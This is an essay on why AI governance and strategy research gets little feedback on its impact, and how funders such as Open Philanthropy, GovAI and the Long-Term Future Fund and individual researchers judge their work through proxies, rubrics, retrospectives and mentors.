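# Weak feedback loops in AI governance and strategy research, and how researchers cope

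## Why AI governance research gets so little feedback

AI governance researchers study the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. AI strategy researchers study which goals are worth pursuing as AI advances, and in what order. Both groups work in universities, think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), government offices and AI companies, and philanthropic funders pay for much of their work. Some study immediate questions, such as how a regulator should audit a model, but many are trying to lower the chance of a catastrophe that may never happen.

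AI governance researchers seldom find out whether they succeeded. In a feedback loop, someone acts, sees the result, and uses it to act better next time. For example, the staff of a malaria programme hand out bed nets in some districts, compare clinic cases there over the next rainy season with cases in districts that got no nets, and change the following year's plan. The counts are noisy, since rainfall varies and some sick people never reach a clinic, but they directly measure what the staff care about, and new ones come in every year. In most AI governance research the loop is weak because results come late, are mixed up with other causes, can be read in opposite ways, or never come.

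Asking whether a piece of research worked can mean asking whether its claims about companies, governments and technology were true, or whether anything went better because of it. The answers can differ, since a mistaken paper can shape a law while a correct one goes unread. Correctness and impact also interfere with each other. If an analyst warns that two governments are about to race to automate their militaries, and no race follows because both take the warning seriously, the analyst has done a great deal of good but looks wrong.

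### One paper, from publication to risk

Suppose a researcher publishes a paper proposing that AI developers should have a legal duty to report serious incidents to a regulator. Download counts come within days and citations within a year or two, but both measure attention, and the researcher would rather know whether the few dozen people who could act on the paper have read it. One legislative aide might take an idea from the summary and never tell anyone. Another might reply that the paper was very helpful, but aides routinely say this, so the researcher learns little from it.

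Suppose a think tank publishes a paper proposing a policy, and some months later a senator agrees to sponsor a bill. By then, the senator's office has also heard from company lobbyists, two other think tanks with similar proposals, and constituents alarmed by a news story. The paper's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Even the senator may not know whether the paper changed the decision.

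The bill passes two years later, with a longer reporting deadline and an exemption for small firms. This is about the clearest feedback the researcher will ever get, but it concerns a different law from the one in the paper. Companies then start to file reports, and the number doubles in the second year. The researcher can't tell from the count alone whether AI systems are causing more trouble, which would be bad news, or companies have become more candid, which would be good.

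Researchers can't observe whether a change in company behaviour has reduced the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the law cuts the chance of a catastrophe this decade from 5% to 4%. Out of a hundred such decades, ninety-five would have had no catastrophe anyway, four have one despite the law, and one avoids it because of the law. People living through that one decade can't distinguish it from the ninety-five, because they see no catastrophe in either case.

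Most of the path from policy research to its results is sometimes visible. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (a large American funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), opened *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) with an example. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, and Ash Carter and others wrote its report on the control of Soviet nuclear weapons. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later recalled building a consensus among senators within three or four weeks. Carter helped draft the bill, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

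The attribution is shaky even though there was an identifiable report, a known meeting, a statute, and objects that inspectors could count. According to a later account by Carter and William Perry, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The number of dismantled warheads is also only a proxy for what mattered, the number of weapons that would otherwise have reached terrorists or hostile states.

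### What experience can teach

In many trades, people develop good judgment through years of practice, without carefully measuring their results. Whether people in AI governance can do the same depends on what they can observe as they work.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, distinguish the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. A learning environment is kind when the two match closely and wicked when they don't. Chess is kind because players learn from the same game they compete in. AI governance researchers learn largely from editors, conference audiences and grant committees, but they apply the lessons to predicting how companies and states will behave around AI systems that don't exist yet. They may well get better every year at what editors and committees reward without necessarily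 getting better at those predictions.

The psychologist Gary Klein spent his career studying the skilled hunches of people such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of confident professionals. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed. Their first condition for trusting it is a high-validity environment, where identifiable cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. The second is an adequate chance to learn those relationships through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Kahneman and Klein put long-term forecasts of political events at the other extreme, in an environment of close to zero validity.

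Much of AI strategy rests on long-term forecasts of political events, with a fast-moving technology added.

Misleading feedback can also do more harm than no feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and confirmed his hunches. Similarly, if an analyst predicted an AI arms race and the warnings persuaded a government to speed up AI development, the prediction would seem to be confirmed partly because the analyst had made it.

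The finding that seems most relevant to working researchers is what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, which means having real skill in some parts of a job and none in others. Intelligence analysts and finance professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with the short-term judgments then makes them more confident about the long-term ones. A policy researcher can become good at predicting which committee will take up a bill and feel equally sure that the bill would make the world safer, despite having no comparable record of predicting such effects. Kahneman and Klein advise ignoring how confident experts feel and looking at the environment in which they learned.

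### Choosing goals without strategic clarity

If experience is an unreliable guide to what helps, researchers and funders have to choose their goals some other way. In his 2020 post, Muehlhauser described how hard Open Philanthropy found it to choose intermediate goals, which are things achievable now, such as a reporting law, that people pursue because they should improve later outcomes. He wrote that it was difficult to know which of these goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, by which he meant AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. He had no concrete list of such goals at the time because his expectations about their effects were still changing too much.

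AI governance researchers have trouble knowing whether their goals are achievable. A larger problem is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead in AI to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring economic growth and easier politics, or it might leave less time to prepare. Sign uncertainty makes the feedback problem much worse. Malaria workers know that fewer cases are good, but a governance researcher can see the law they wanted pass as drafted and still not know whether it was a good outcome.

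His follow-up, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), named three bottlenecks. First, very few people shared his longtermist outlook, which gives great weight to the far future, and fewer still also had the skills for AI governance. Second, the field lacked the strategic clarity and forecasting ability to know which intermediate goals were worth funding, or even better than doing nothing. Third, it was hard to define research projects that would provide that clarity, especially ones that people without a longtermist outlook could carry out. These bottlenecks reinforce each other. With more clarity, a funder could pay anyone pursuing the right goals, whatever their reasons, but getting that clarity takes research, which seemed to need the few people who had both the outlook and the skills.

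Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other veterans of the field, and reported very little consensus. They disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, possibly just because the field had more veterans. Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics had been easier to steer. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had done research to try to clarify these questions, but he wasn't sure it had helped much. Partly for that reason, he advised newcomers to build skills and credibility for later.

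All this comes from one funder's account of private conversations, and he didn't tally who believed what. He wrote that a funder can have enough clarity to act even when experts disagree, but he took the disagreement in this field as a sign that its questions are hard to resolve with evidence.

### Has the disagreement narrowed?

Open Philanthropy then commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023). In October and November 2022, researchers there wrote to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Respondents rated 53 possible goals on a scale from −3 to +3, according to how excited or worried they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on each goal for at least five years. Michael Aird, who helped run the survey, described the results on the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Aird on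 Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023).

Respondents liked better security and monitoring for very large computing clusters, government spending on security features in AI chips, and convincing people at leading companies that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. They disliked government spending on AI research in general. The standard deviation of the scores was about 1.3 points, roughly the distance from neutral to a little excited, which Aird called an okay amount of consensus. Respondents also rated how likely further research or debate was to change their answers, and the average rating was near the middle of the scale. Aird's own impression, based on more than the survey, was that people in the field disagree quite a bit.

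Agreement was probably somewhat weaker than these numbers suggest. The designers left out most goals they thought were bad ideas, and they asked respondents to imagine a funder acting with its usual care. The questions also didn't tie each goal to a particular plan, and whether pursuing a goal helps or hurts can depend on the plan. Aird's example was the October 2022 American controls on chip exports to China. They probably help if the plan is for the United States and its allies to police AI development, and probably hurt if the plan is a treaty that includes China, though he could also see them giving America leverage to get such a treaty.

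*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* became dated quickly because ChatGPT came out just after the fieldwork. In a comment under the survey's Alignment Forum post, a co-author warned that it might already read oddly and said the team would "perhaps" run a follow-up in a year or two. No follow-up seems to have appeared, so there is no like-for-like measure of whether opinion has converged.

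Newer evidence shows agreement on several neighbouring questions, but a person could accept all of it and still not know which bill to support. In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society about 50 safety and governance practices, and majorities supported 49 of them. These were things a company could do, such as assessing risks before releasing a model, and it is harder to think of ways for them to backfire. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported a high level of agreement on what technical researchers should study, though its purpose was to record points of agreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, and they assigned most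 of the responsibility to leading AI developers and governance bodies.

Views on policy itself have moved, but tentatively. In 2020 Muehlhauser had no list of policy ideas, but by April 2023 he had published one, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023). It included licences for the most advanced models, security features on chips, and incident reporting. He warned that the policies could still prove net harmful, either on further analysis or once in force. A footnote describes how his view of one policy had already reversed. A year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research. He now weakly expected them to do harm, because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner, and he added that more analysis could change his mind again. He had changed his mind because of other people's analysis, and he cited no observed results of the subsidies.

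The funder's leadership later took much the same position. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's 2020 questions and report greater agreement since then about the worst risks. They also see "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about how policy levers might shape risks and benefits. They respond by testing different theories of change (the steps by which they expect a piece of work to lead to a better outcome) and adapting as they learn. This seems sensible, but it assumes that the tests will produce informative results, and they give no example of a theory of change that failed its test. In a call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving tells applicants that its staff disagree on many points. Outside the funder, AI Futures Project's forecasters write in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that they are entirely comfortable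 with "only a few specific policies".

Meanwhile, funders have stopped waiting for clarity. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving staff say they expect to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, including grants for technical research. They now name their own staff time as the main constraint, as does Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

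### What an early signal is worth

Muehlhauser's 2020 post has a footnote that puts numbers on sign uncertainty, and a small extension of it gives a price for missing feedback. He compares two grants of $1 million each. The safer grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000.

The riskier grant has the same 40% chance of success, a 40% chance of producing nothing, and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

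0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000.

The riskier grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is worth only half as much as the safer one, so a funder with a minimum return per dollar may have to turn it down. Muehlhauser argued that his employer, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes, can tolerate far more grants that do nothing than grants that do damage.

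To extend the example in his footnote, suppose the funder could learn before paying whether the riskier grant would do harm, and could decline it if so. The 20% chance of losing 100 units would then become a 20% chance of no gain or loss.

| | +100 units | Nothing | −100 units | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer grant | 40% | 60% | none | 40 |
| Riskier grant | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 |
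| Riskier grant, declined if harmful | 40% | 60% | none | 40 |

The early signal doubles the riskier grant's value, from 20 units to 40. The funder also keeps the $1 million one time in five, so average spending falls to $800,000 and each unit costs $20,000, less than under the safer grant.

Real signals are sometimes wrong. Let *d* be the share of harmful grants that the signal catches, and *f* the share of good grants that it wrongly stops. Catching all the harmful grants saves 20 units and stopping all the good ones loses 40, so the signal is worth 20*d* − 40*f*. A signal that caught every harmful grant but also stopped half of the good ones would be worth nothing, and if it stopped more than half, the funder would do better to ignore it.

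The timing of feedback matters at least as much as its accuracy. If the harm shows only after the money is spent, the riskier grant is still worth 20 units on average, however clear the lesson. That lesson can improve only the next decision, and only if the next grant is similar enough and AI hasn't changed too much in the meantime.

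## Measuring impact by proxies

Researchers and funders who can't wait for results use proxies, measurable stand-ins such as citations or changes to a bill. To choose a good proxy, they first have to decide what the research is supposed to produce, which may mostly be something other than papers.

### What the research is supposed to produce

In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was then GovAI's director, proposed an asset-decision model of research impact. In this model, research creates assets that somebody, such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state, later uses to make an important decision well. Assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

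Dafoe used the term "product model" for the view that research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. This view suits vaccine research, where nearly all the value is in having a vaccine. He thought it suited AI governance badly, and guessed that "perhaps ~80%" of the value there came from other assets, a view he called the field-building model. These assets build up as researchers become more competent by doing the work, thoughtful people gain authority, junior people get training and jobs, and experts from other fields start to pay attention.

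His reason was that any plan written many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on bargaining between Washington and Moscow, espionage, technical details and the temperaments of a few officials. No paper from 1913 could have covered all that, but people who had thought hard about the problem and had the trust of those in power could have adapted as they went.

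Dafoe added that researchers might still do best by concentrating on good papers. Governments similarly award science grants on the merits of the research but justify the spending by the skilled workers and new businesses that come with it. If he's right, it can make sense for researchers to focus on papers even though papers are a poor measure of their impact.

The 80% figure is a guess by the head of an organisation that trained researchers. It may also be out of date. In 2020 the big decisions seemed years away, but AI companies and governments now ask GovAI for help with policies they are writing, so the written answers may be worth relatively more. The field-building model also makes failure hard to detect. If nobody reads a paper, the funder can still say, often correctly, that its author learned a lot by writing it.

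### What GovAI counts

In its annual report for 2020, GovAI counted two major reports, 15 academic publications, a syllabus, and five op-eds and blog posts. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had begun to require a statement of broader impact with each paper, and GovAI researchers helped write a guide to these statements. As some evidence of reach, GovAI reported that the guide got over 14,000 views, more than the conference's roughly 12,000 abstract submissions. That is impressive for a policy document, but page views don't measure whether anyone wrote a franker statement or dropped a harmful project.

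GovAI's later reports include much more about people. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that applications for its three-month fellowships rose from 670 to 9,700 in a year, for 36 places. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 18,000 applications and 81 fellows, though the director's introduction gives 74 fellows. About 60% of alumni had settled into a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. GovAI's website lists the governments and companies it has advised and places where alumni have worked, including the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI. These figures and lists reflect Dafoe's other assets more closely than a publication count does.

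The 60% figure is hard to interpret because GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 200, and the people it accepted probably had good prospects already. In GovAI's 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. But alumni can't observe the career they would have had otherwise, and they know no better than anyone else how much impact they will have.

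GovAI could learn more by following up with the applicants it narrowly rejected. If half of them were working in AI governance a year later, the fellowship would be adding about ten percentage points to the placement rate rather than sixty. GovAI has already built a database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve selection and support, so adding the rejected applicants might take little extra work.

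Some of this measurement influences decisions. Alumni told GovAI in the 2024 survey that the professional networks they had gained mattered a great deal to their careers, so GovAI planned more alumni events and held its first reunion the next year. It has no feedback this direct on its research. Ben Garfinkel, the current director, wrote in both reports that GovAI's analysis is meant to increase clarity and reduce uncertainty for decision-makers. Those effects are hard to measure, and GovAI mostly reports output (a record year for research in 2024 and again in 2025) and demand (a growing number of requests for expert input). Demand seems the better sign, since officials who ask for advice spend their own time on it.

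### Which proxies to trust

A good proxy rises when the work gets better and doesn't rise otherwise. None of the usual ones does well on both counts.

| Proxy | Does it rise when the work is better? | How can it rise when the work isn't better? |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Weakly, since reviewers stop some bad papers | Researchers split one paper into three |
| Citations | Somewhat, among academics | The topic comes into fashion, or critics cite the paper |
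| Meetings with officials | Somewhat, since busy people avoid useless visitors | Advocates meet junior staff who have no say |
| Edits to bills | Often, if drafters would not have made the edit anyway | Drafters accept harmless wording to be polite |
| Alumni placements | Yes, if the training adds skill | The programme picks people who would have found jobs anyway |
| Adoption in law | Sometimes, years later | The policy was already popular |

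Advocates can't inflate the number of laws passed as easily as researchers can inflate a publication count. But laws take years to pass and have many causes, so they are weaker evidence about any one person's work. And because of sign uncertainty, even a change to a law that someone did cause could turn out to be for the worse.

Proxies that depend on publicity, such as counts of op-eds and press mentions, will also overrate people who write op-eds if most progress happens behind the scenes. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, argued in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, company safety policies and controls on chip exports. These measures had been adopted, but he did not show that they helped, and Aird had pointed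 out that the chip controls could hurt under some plans.

### The dispute over scoring rubrics

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that AI safety funders have no viable feedback loop. He wrote that most funders can start out ignorant and improve because they see which of their grants succeed, but that AI governance funders can't, so nothing corrects their instincts. He looked up the staff of five large funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many had been researchers, which he thought helped explain why American AI governance had, by his estimate, three researchers for every advocate.

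Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish scoring rubrics. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where a housing programme might earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had pledged and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever his team couldn't count, and applicants could see the results. For AI policy, he suggested counting meetings with politicians, favourable press coverage, endorsements in congressional press releases, and the number and importance of edits to bills. Under his proposal, grantmakers could overrule the total if they explained why in writing. He estimated that a funder giving over $100 million a year could find at least $600,000 for this in a normal overhead budget.

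Green-Lowe had an obvious stake in the matter, since Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned his group down, and it had run out of money to pay its staff. That is a reason to be careful with his account of the refusals, but it isn't evidence about whether rubrics would work. He published the rejection emails. In one, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy thinking but doubted its political aptitude, and judged that its counterfactual impact fell below an especially high bar for lobbying organisations. It gave no scores. Open Philanthropy had published criteria, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but it applied them "holistically", judging each application as a whole.

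One grantmaker defended the vagueness by citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The grantmaker argued that if funders scored advocates on how many meetings they had with Congress, advocates would book hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. He pointed out that restaurants know what is on a hygiene inspector's checklist, and the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen.

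This is a fair answer to the worry about gaming, but the restaurant example depends on inspectors having good evidence that dirty kitchens make people ill. Nobody has comparable evidence about how much a good meeting with a congressional aide lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, and adding items to the rubric won't provide it. The problem hardly comes up with homelessness, because a person sleeping in a clean bed is most of what the funder wanted.

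Other grantmakers defended individual judgment. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a principal investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, and other managers could also score it. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was historically between 2.0 and 2.5 and later 2.9. Green-Lowe objected that this only puts a number on a subjective judgment. A fund manager told him that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so it has no universal criteria. Similarly, Muehlhauser wrote in his lukeprog posts that even the AI-focused staff at Open Philanthropy disagreed a lot about which grants were good enough, and that they never decided by majority vote.

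Keeping a range of views seems wise when nobody knows which theory is right, since a single rubric would apply one theory to every grant. But averaging the managers' scores hides how much they disagree. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 average 3.0, and so do scores of 5, 5 and −1, so both grants pass a threshold of 2.9 even though one manager thinks the second would do harm.

To show applicants where its threshold lay, the fund published *The grant decision boundary*, a list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, with the details fictionalised to protect applicants. The list probably helps people decide whether to apply, but they can't use it to check the fund's judgment because the fictionalised details prevent them from following up on the grants.

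In the discussion that followed, one commenter noted that funders often hold private information about a group and have good reasons not to criticise it in public. Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund said that very few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers, which makes it expensive to hire enough of them. Green-Lowe suggested recruiting from mainstream foundations and leaving the technical questions to part-time advisers.

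The deepest disagreement was about cost-effectiveness. A Long-Term Future Fund manager suggested to Green-Lowe that funders compare projects in micro-dooms. Averting one micro-doom means lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, so a project that lowers it by 0.01 percentage points averts 100. If that project costs $2 million, each micro-doom averted costs $20,000. But the number of micro-dooms averted is hard to estimate. If a realistic estimate ranges from 1 to 1,000, the cost per micro-doom ranges from $2 million down to $2,000, and most competing projects will fall in that range. The same manager later told Green-Lowe that accurate estimates are so difficult that grantmakers mostly have to make best-guess qualitative judgments.

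Green-Lowe thought a rough estimate with realistic error bars was better than none. He argued that if funders can't get even the order of magnitude right, they don't know enough to choose between individual projects, and should fund every plausible grant in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy. This last step fails because, to know that advocacy is more effective than research, funders would need the kind of estimate he had just supposed they couldn't make.

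Rubrics are probably still worth having, because grantmakers have to write down their reasons and applicants can see what to aim for. But rubrics don't create the missing feedback loop. When a commenter objected that advocates can track their progress in some detail, Green-Lowe agreed that he had spoken too loosely. He said these grants could be assessed, but that doing so took deliberate effort and there was little established method to follow.

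### What success stories can show

When scores and counts fail to persuade, people tell success stories. The best known is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which dismantled Soviet warheads after Carter's 1991 report. The evidence that the report influenced the programme is good but incomplete. It comes mainly from Nunn and Carter, who both took part, and the senators already had a similar plan, so the report may have made the law come sooner and work better without causing it. The dismantled warheads are at least some evidence that the programme did good.

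Compute thresholds, which limit a rule to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, are a comparable case in AI policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. GovAI's report for 2024 describes research on the role of these thresholds in regulation. It also says that Markus Anderljung, GovAI's policy director, was a vice-chair in drawing up the code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the Act, and that other staff gave the European Commission expert opinions on the Act's scope.

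This is solid evidence that GovAI had access to the people writing the rules, although it comes from GovAI itself. It doesn't show that the 2024 research produced the thresholds, because the executive order came out before that research and EU negotiators had agreed on the outline of the Act by December 2023. Earlier papers by GovAI and others may well have helped, and so may officials' desire for a number they could check before anyone had tested a model. GovAI has a stronger claim to have shaped how companies comply with the Act than to have put the threshold in it.

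Whether the thresholds do any good is a separate question. Answering it requires evidence that they catch dangerous models without catching too many harmless ones, that companies take more care as a result, and that the extra care prevents harm. Some of GovAI's later work bears on the first of these. Its researchers forecast how many models would cross various thresholds by 2028. They also studied the shift towards inference scaling, in which developers get better results by using more computation when a model runs. A threshold based on training alone doesn't count that computation. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the American threshold lasted only fifteen months, too short a time for anyone to learn much about its effect on safety.

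In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell, who had just spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, wrote that funders like it have a strong record of starting organisations that would not otherwise exist. His main example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The small early grant plausibly made a big difference, since few other funders would have looked at the project.

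But many of the most impressive wins Hazell knew of were "fairly sensitive", so he could only offer a couple of well-known examples and say "trust me bro". He advised people considering a grantmaking career to ask grantmakers privately for more. Secrecy can be reasonable, since an official who takes advice from a funded group may not want the attention. But it means outsiders see only the successes that funders can publish. They can't tell whether the unpublished ones are better, or how many failures there were.

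The number of failures matters a lot when a funder makes many small bets. Suppose 3% of grants from a fund that chooses well become great successes, compared with 1% from a fund that chooses at random. After 820 grants each, the first fund has about 25 great successes and the second has about 8. Either could publish an article about five inspiring successes, and someone who read both articles couldn't tell which fund to give to.

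### Looking back at old grants

Examining all of a funder's grants, or a random sample, avoids judging it only by the successes people publicize. Sempere (2021) tried this for the Long-Term Future Fund's early rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He used public information and consulted few people, partly to save money and partly to test how much an outsider could learn. He kept the detailed version private because negative evaluations could hurt people who had taken sensible risks, and because some of his evaluations might be wrong. A colleague who read it found few surprises and thought regular readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong could have guessed most of it. This is only weak reassurance that the evaluations were right, because those readers and Sempere relied on much the same public information.

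*Review of past grants*, a later outside review, looked at a single grant from the same fund: $100,000 for a video game about the "stop button problem" (the difficulty of designing an AI that will let people switch it off). It found no concrete results. One of the fund's managers replied that they were no longer excited about speculative advocacy projects like this one, partly because progress reports showed that they rarely worked out, although the fund had made few such grants.

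The fund therefore had a limited feedback loop, and Green-Lowe's original claim was too strong. Its managers could see whether grantees had delivered anything, and they changed their minds when grantees hadn't. Proxies are generally more useful for spotting failure than for confirming success. If developers never finish a game, it can't have taught the public anything, but even a million players wouldn't show that a finished game had changed anything important. On Dafoe's field-building model, an unfinished game might still have had some value, since its developers may have learned something useful.

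The same manager agreed that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluations. The fund had commissioned some and been unhappy with them, and the manager hoped to prioritize better ones over the following half-year, including some on AI governance. No such evaluation seems to have appeared. In 2026 EA Funds announced that it was closing the fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which introduced the replacement, counted more than 820 grants by the old fund since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, and called it "highly impactful" without citing an evaluation.

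The new fund's team expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, with a few large successes making up for the rest. It has promised quarterly reports, including breakdowns by impact assessment, and asks donors to judge it by those reports. It plans to include write-ups of "representative" grants. If those are a fair sample, most should describe projects that achieved little.

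## Learning from mentors, readers and practice

People in their first year of AI governance research have no record to look back on when they choose a question for the next six months, whereas a funder can at least review hundreds of old grants. Most newcomers ask somebody more experienced.

### Research as a start-up

Near the end of his PhD on AI governance, after about two and a half years at the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford research group that has since closed), Toby Shevlane advised new researchers to act like the founders of a "lean startup". Such founders assume that most of their ideas are bad and test cheap versions on customers. A researcher's customers are other researchers and anyone else who might use the work. He thought beginners don't yet know what has an impact, so they should respond to what people they respect find useful.

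He guessed that 80% to 100% of a beginner's project ideas are bad. The first step is therefore to write down at least ten, each with a rough framing and a possible argument or result, and ask a senior person to rank the best few. Asking about a single idea mostly gets polite encouragement. A longer list is also more likely to include a good idea. If each idea has a 20% chance of being good, independently of the others, ten ideas have an 89% chance of including at least one good one, and at 10% per idea the chance is still 65%. But this helps only if the senior person can tell which idea is good.

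The next step is to notice when a puzzle really interests a listener. Shevlane advised rebuilding the project around the exact question that caught their interest. He also suggested imagining that the research reaches a strong, surprising conclusion, and asking whether any regulator or company should then act differently. Then the researcher narrows the question, because a beginner can become expert on something small, particularly by doing tedious work that senior people have no time for. Shevlane, for example, interviewed about 40 AI researchers for his PhD. The researcher shows drafts to a few readers, sets them aside for a week, and revises them many times. In Shevlane's view, a paper has very little value until it is good enough for a busy person to bother reading.

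Advice and colleagues' interest shaped Shevlane's work on GPT-2. Someone he respected told him to concentrate on one of his topics, publication norms in AI research. Soon afterwards, in February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse, and many AI researchers complained on Twitter. Shevlane set aside his planned work and spent the day cataloguing their tweets. Colleagues were more excited than he had expected, somebody suggested adding a few regressions, and he made GPT-2 a case study in his PhD.

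Shevlane's most successful paper began with an argument he had heard in interviews. Some AI researchers thought OpenAI should release GPT-2 openly, because people could then build defences against misuse, such as software that detects machine-written text. Shevlane and Peter Cihon were looking into the history of computer security, and he noticed that security researchers make a similar argument for publishing software flaws, which is that publication pushes the software's maker to fix them. He doubted that the comparison held, because it wasn't clear how easily anyone could patch a "vulnerability" to AI misuse. When he mentioned this in passing at a GovAI meeting, Jeff Ding told him it was interesting and original. Dafoe became his co-author, and liked a phrase in the draft, "offense-defense balance of scientific knowledge", so much that it became the title.

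Shevlane also gave a counter-example. Colleagues were lukewarm about an early version of his idea of structured access, in which a developer lets people use an AI model through a controlled service instead of handing over the model. He wrote the paper anyway because, he said, he had enough experience by then to trust his own ideas a little more. His colleagues got excited when they saw a draft, and more so when he gave a talk. A short pitch may be a poor test of an idea, in which case beginners who follow his method will drop some good projects before anyone has seen a draft.

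In all three stories, readers ended up liking the work. Shevlane wrote that the offence-defence paper was great for his career, but he gave no evidence that it led any developer to release a model more wisely.

### Whose taste?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar complaint in the comments. Much of the method seemed to him a formula for getting senior researchers' attention and writing something they would like. He thought this might suit AI governance as Dafoe studied it, where senior people could hand sub-problems to junior ones, but not fields where researchers were still working out what the questions were. He also thought some young people have great ideas. He estimated that about 20% of students at ESPR, a selective summer programme, had generally good ideas while still at school or in their first year of university.

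Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who did his PhD at Berkeley, disagreed with most of this. He guessed that more than 95% of new AI PhD students at Berkeley have bad ideas in Shevlane's sense, and that over 80% of those who finish would call their early ideas significantly worse than their later ones. He thought beginners often don't know the existing work, misunderstand the field's goals, or lack intuitions from hands-on experience, and that cleverness rarely makes up for this. In *FAQ* (Shah 2021), his advice for people entering AI alignment research, he wrote that he very rarely saw a first-year student's research instincts beat a professor's, though this was more common from the fourth year on. His rule of thumb was to defer to experts for about three years and then trust your own intuitions.

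Kulveit replied that three years is long enough to retrain somebody's taste. A student who can't find a supervisor for one question may switch to a nearby question that someone will supervise, and later be glad of the change. He suspected that this had delayed quantum computing by decades. Supervisors told young physicists who wondered what quantum mechanics meant to "shut up and calculate", and the students learned to admire difficult integrals and look down on the simpler mathematics that quantum information theory needed. Shah thought this sounded like a just-so story but accepted that the risk was possible. If Kulveit is right, even a real survey of Berkeley graduates wouldn't settle the argument, because they would judge their early ideas with the taste they acquired during the PhD.

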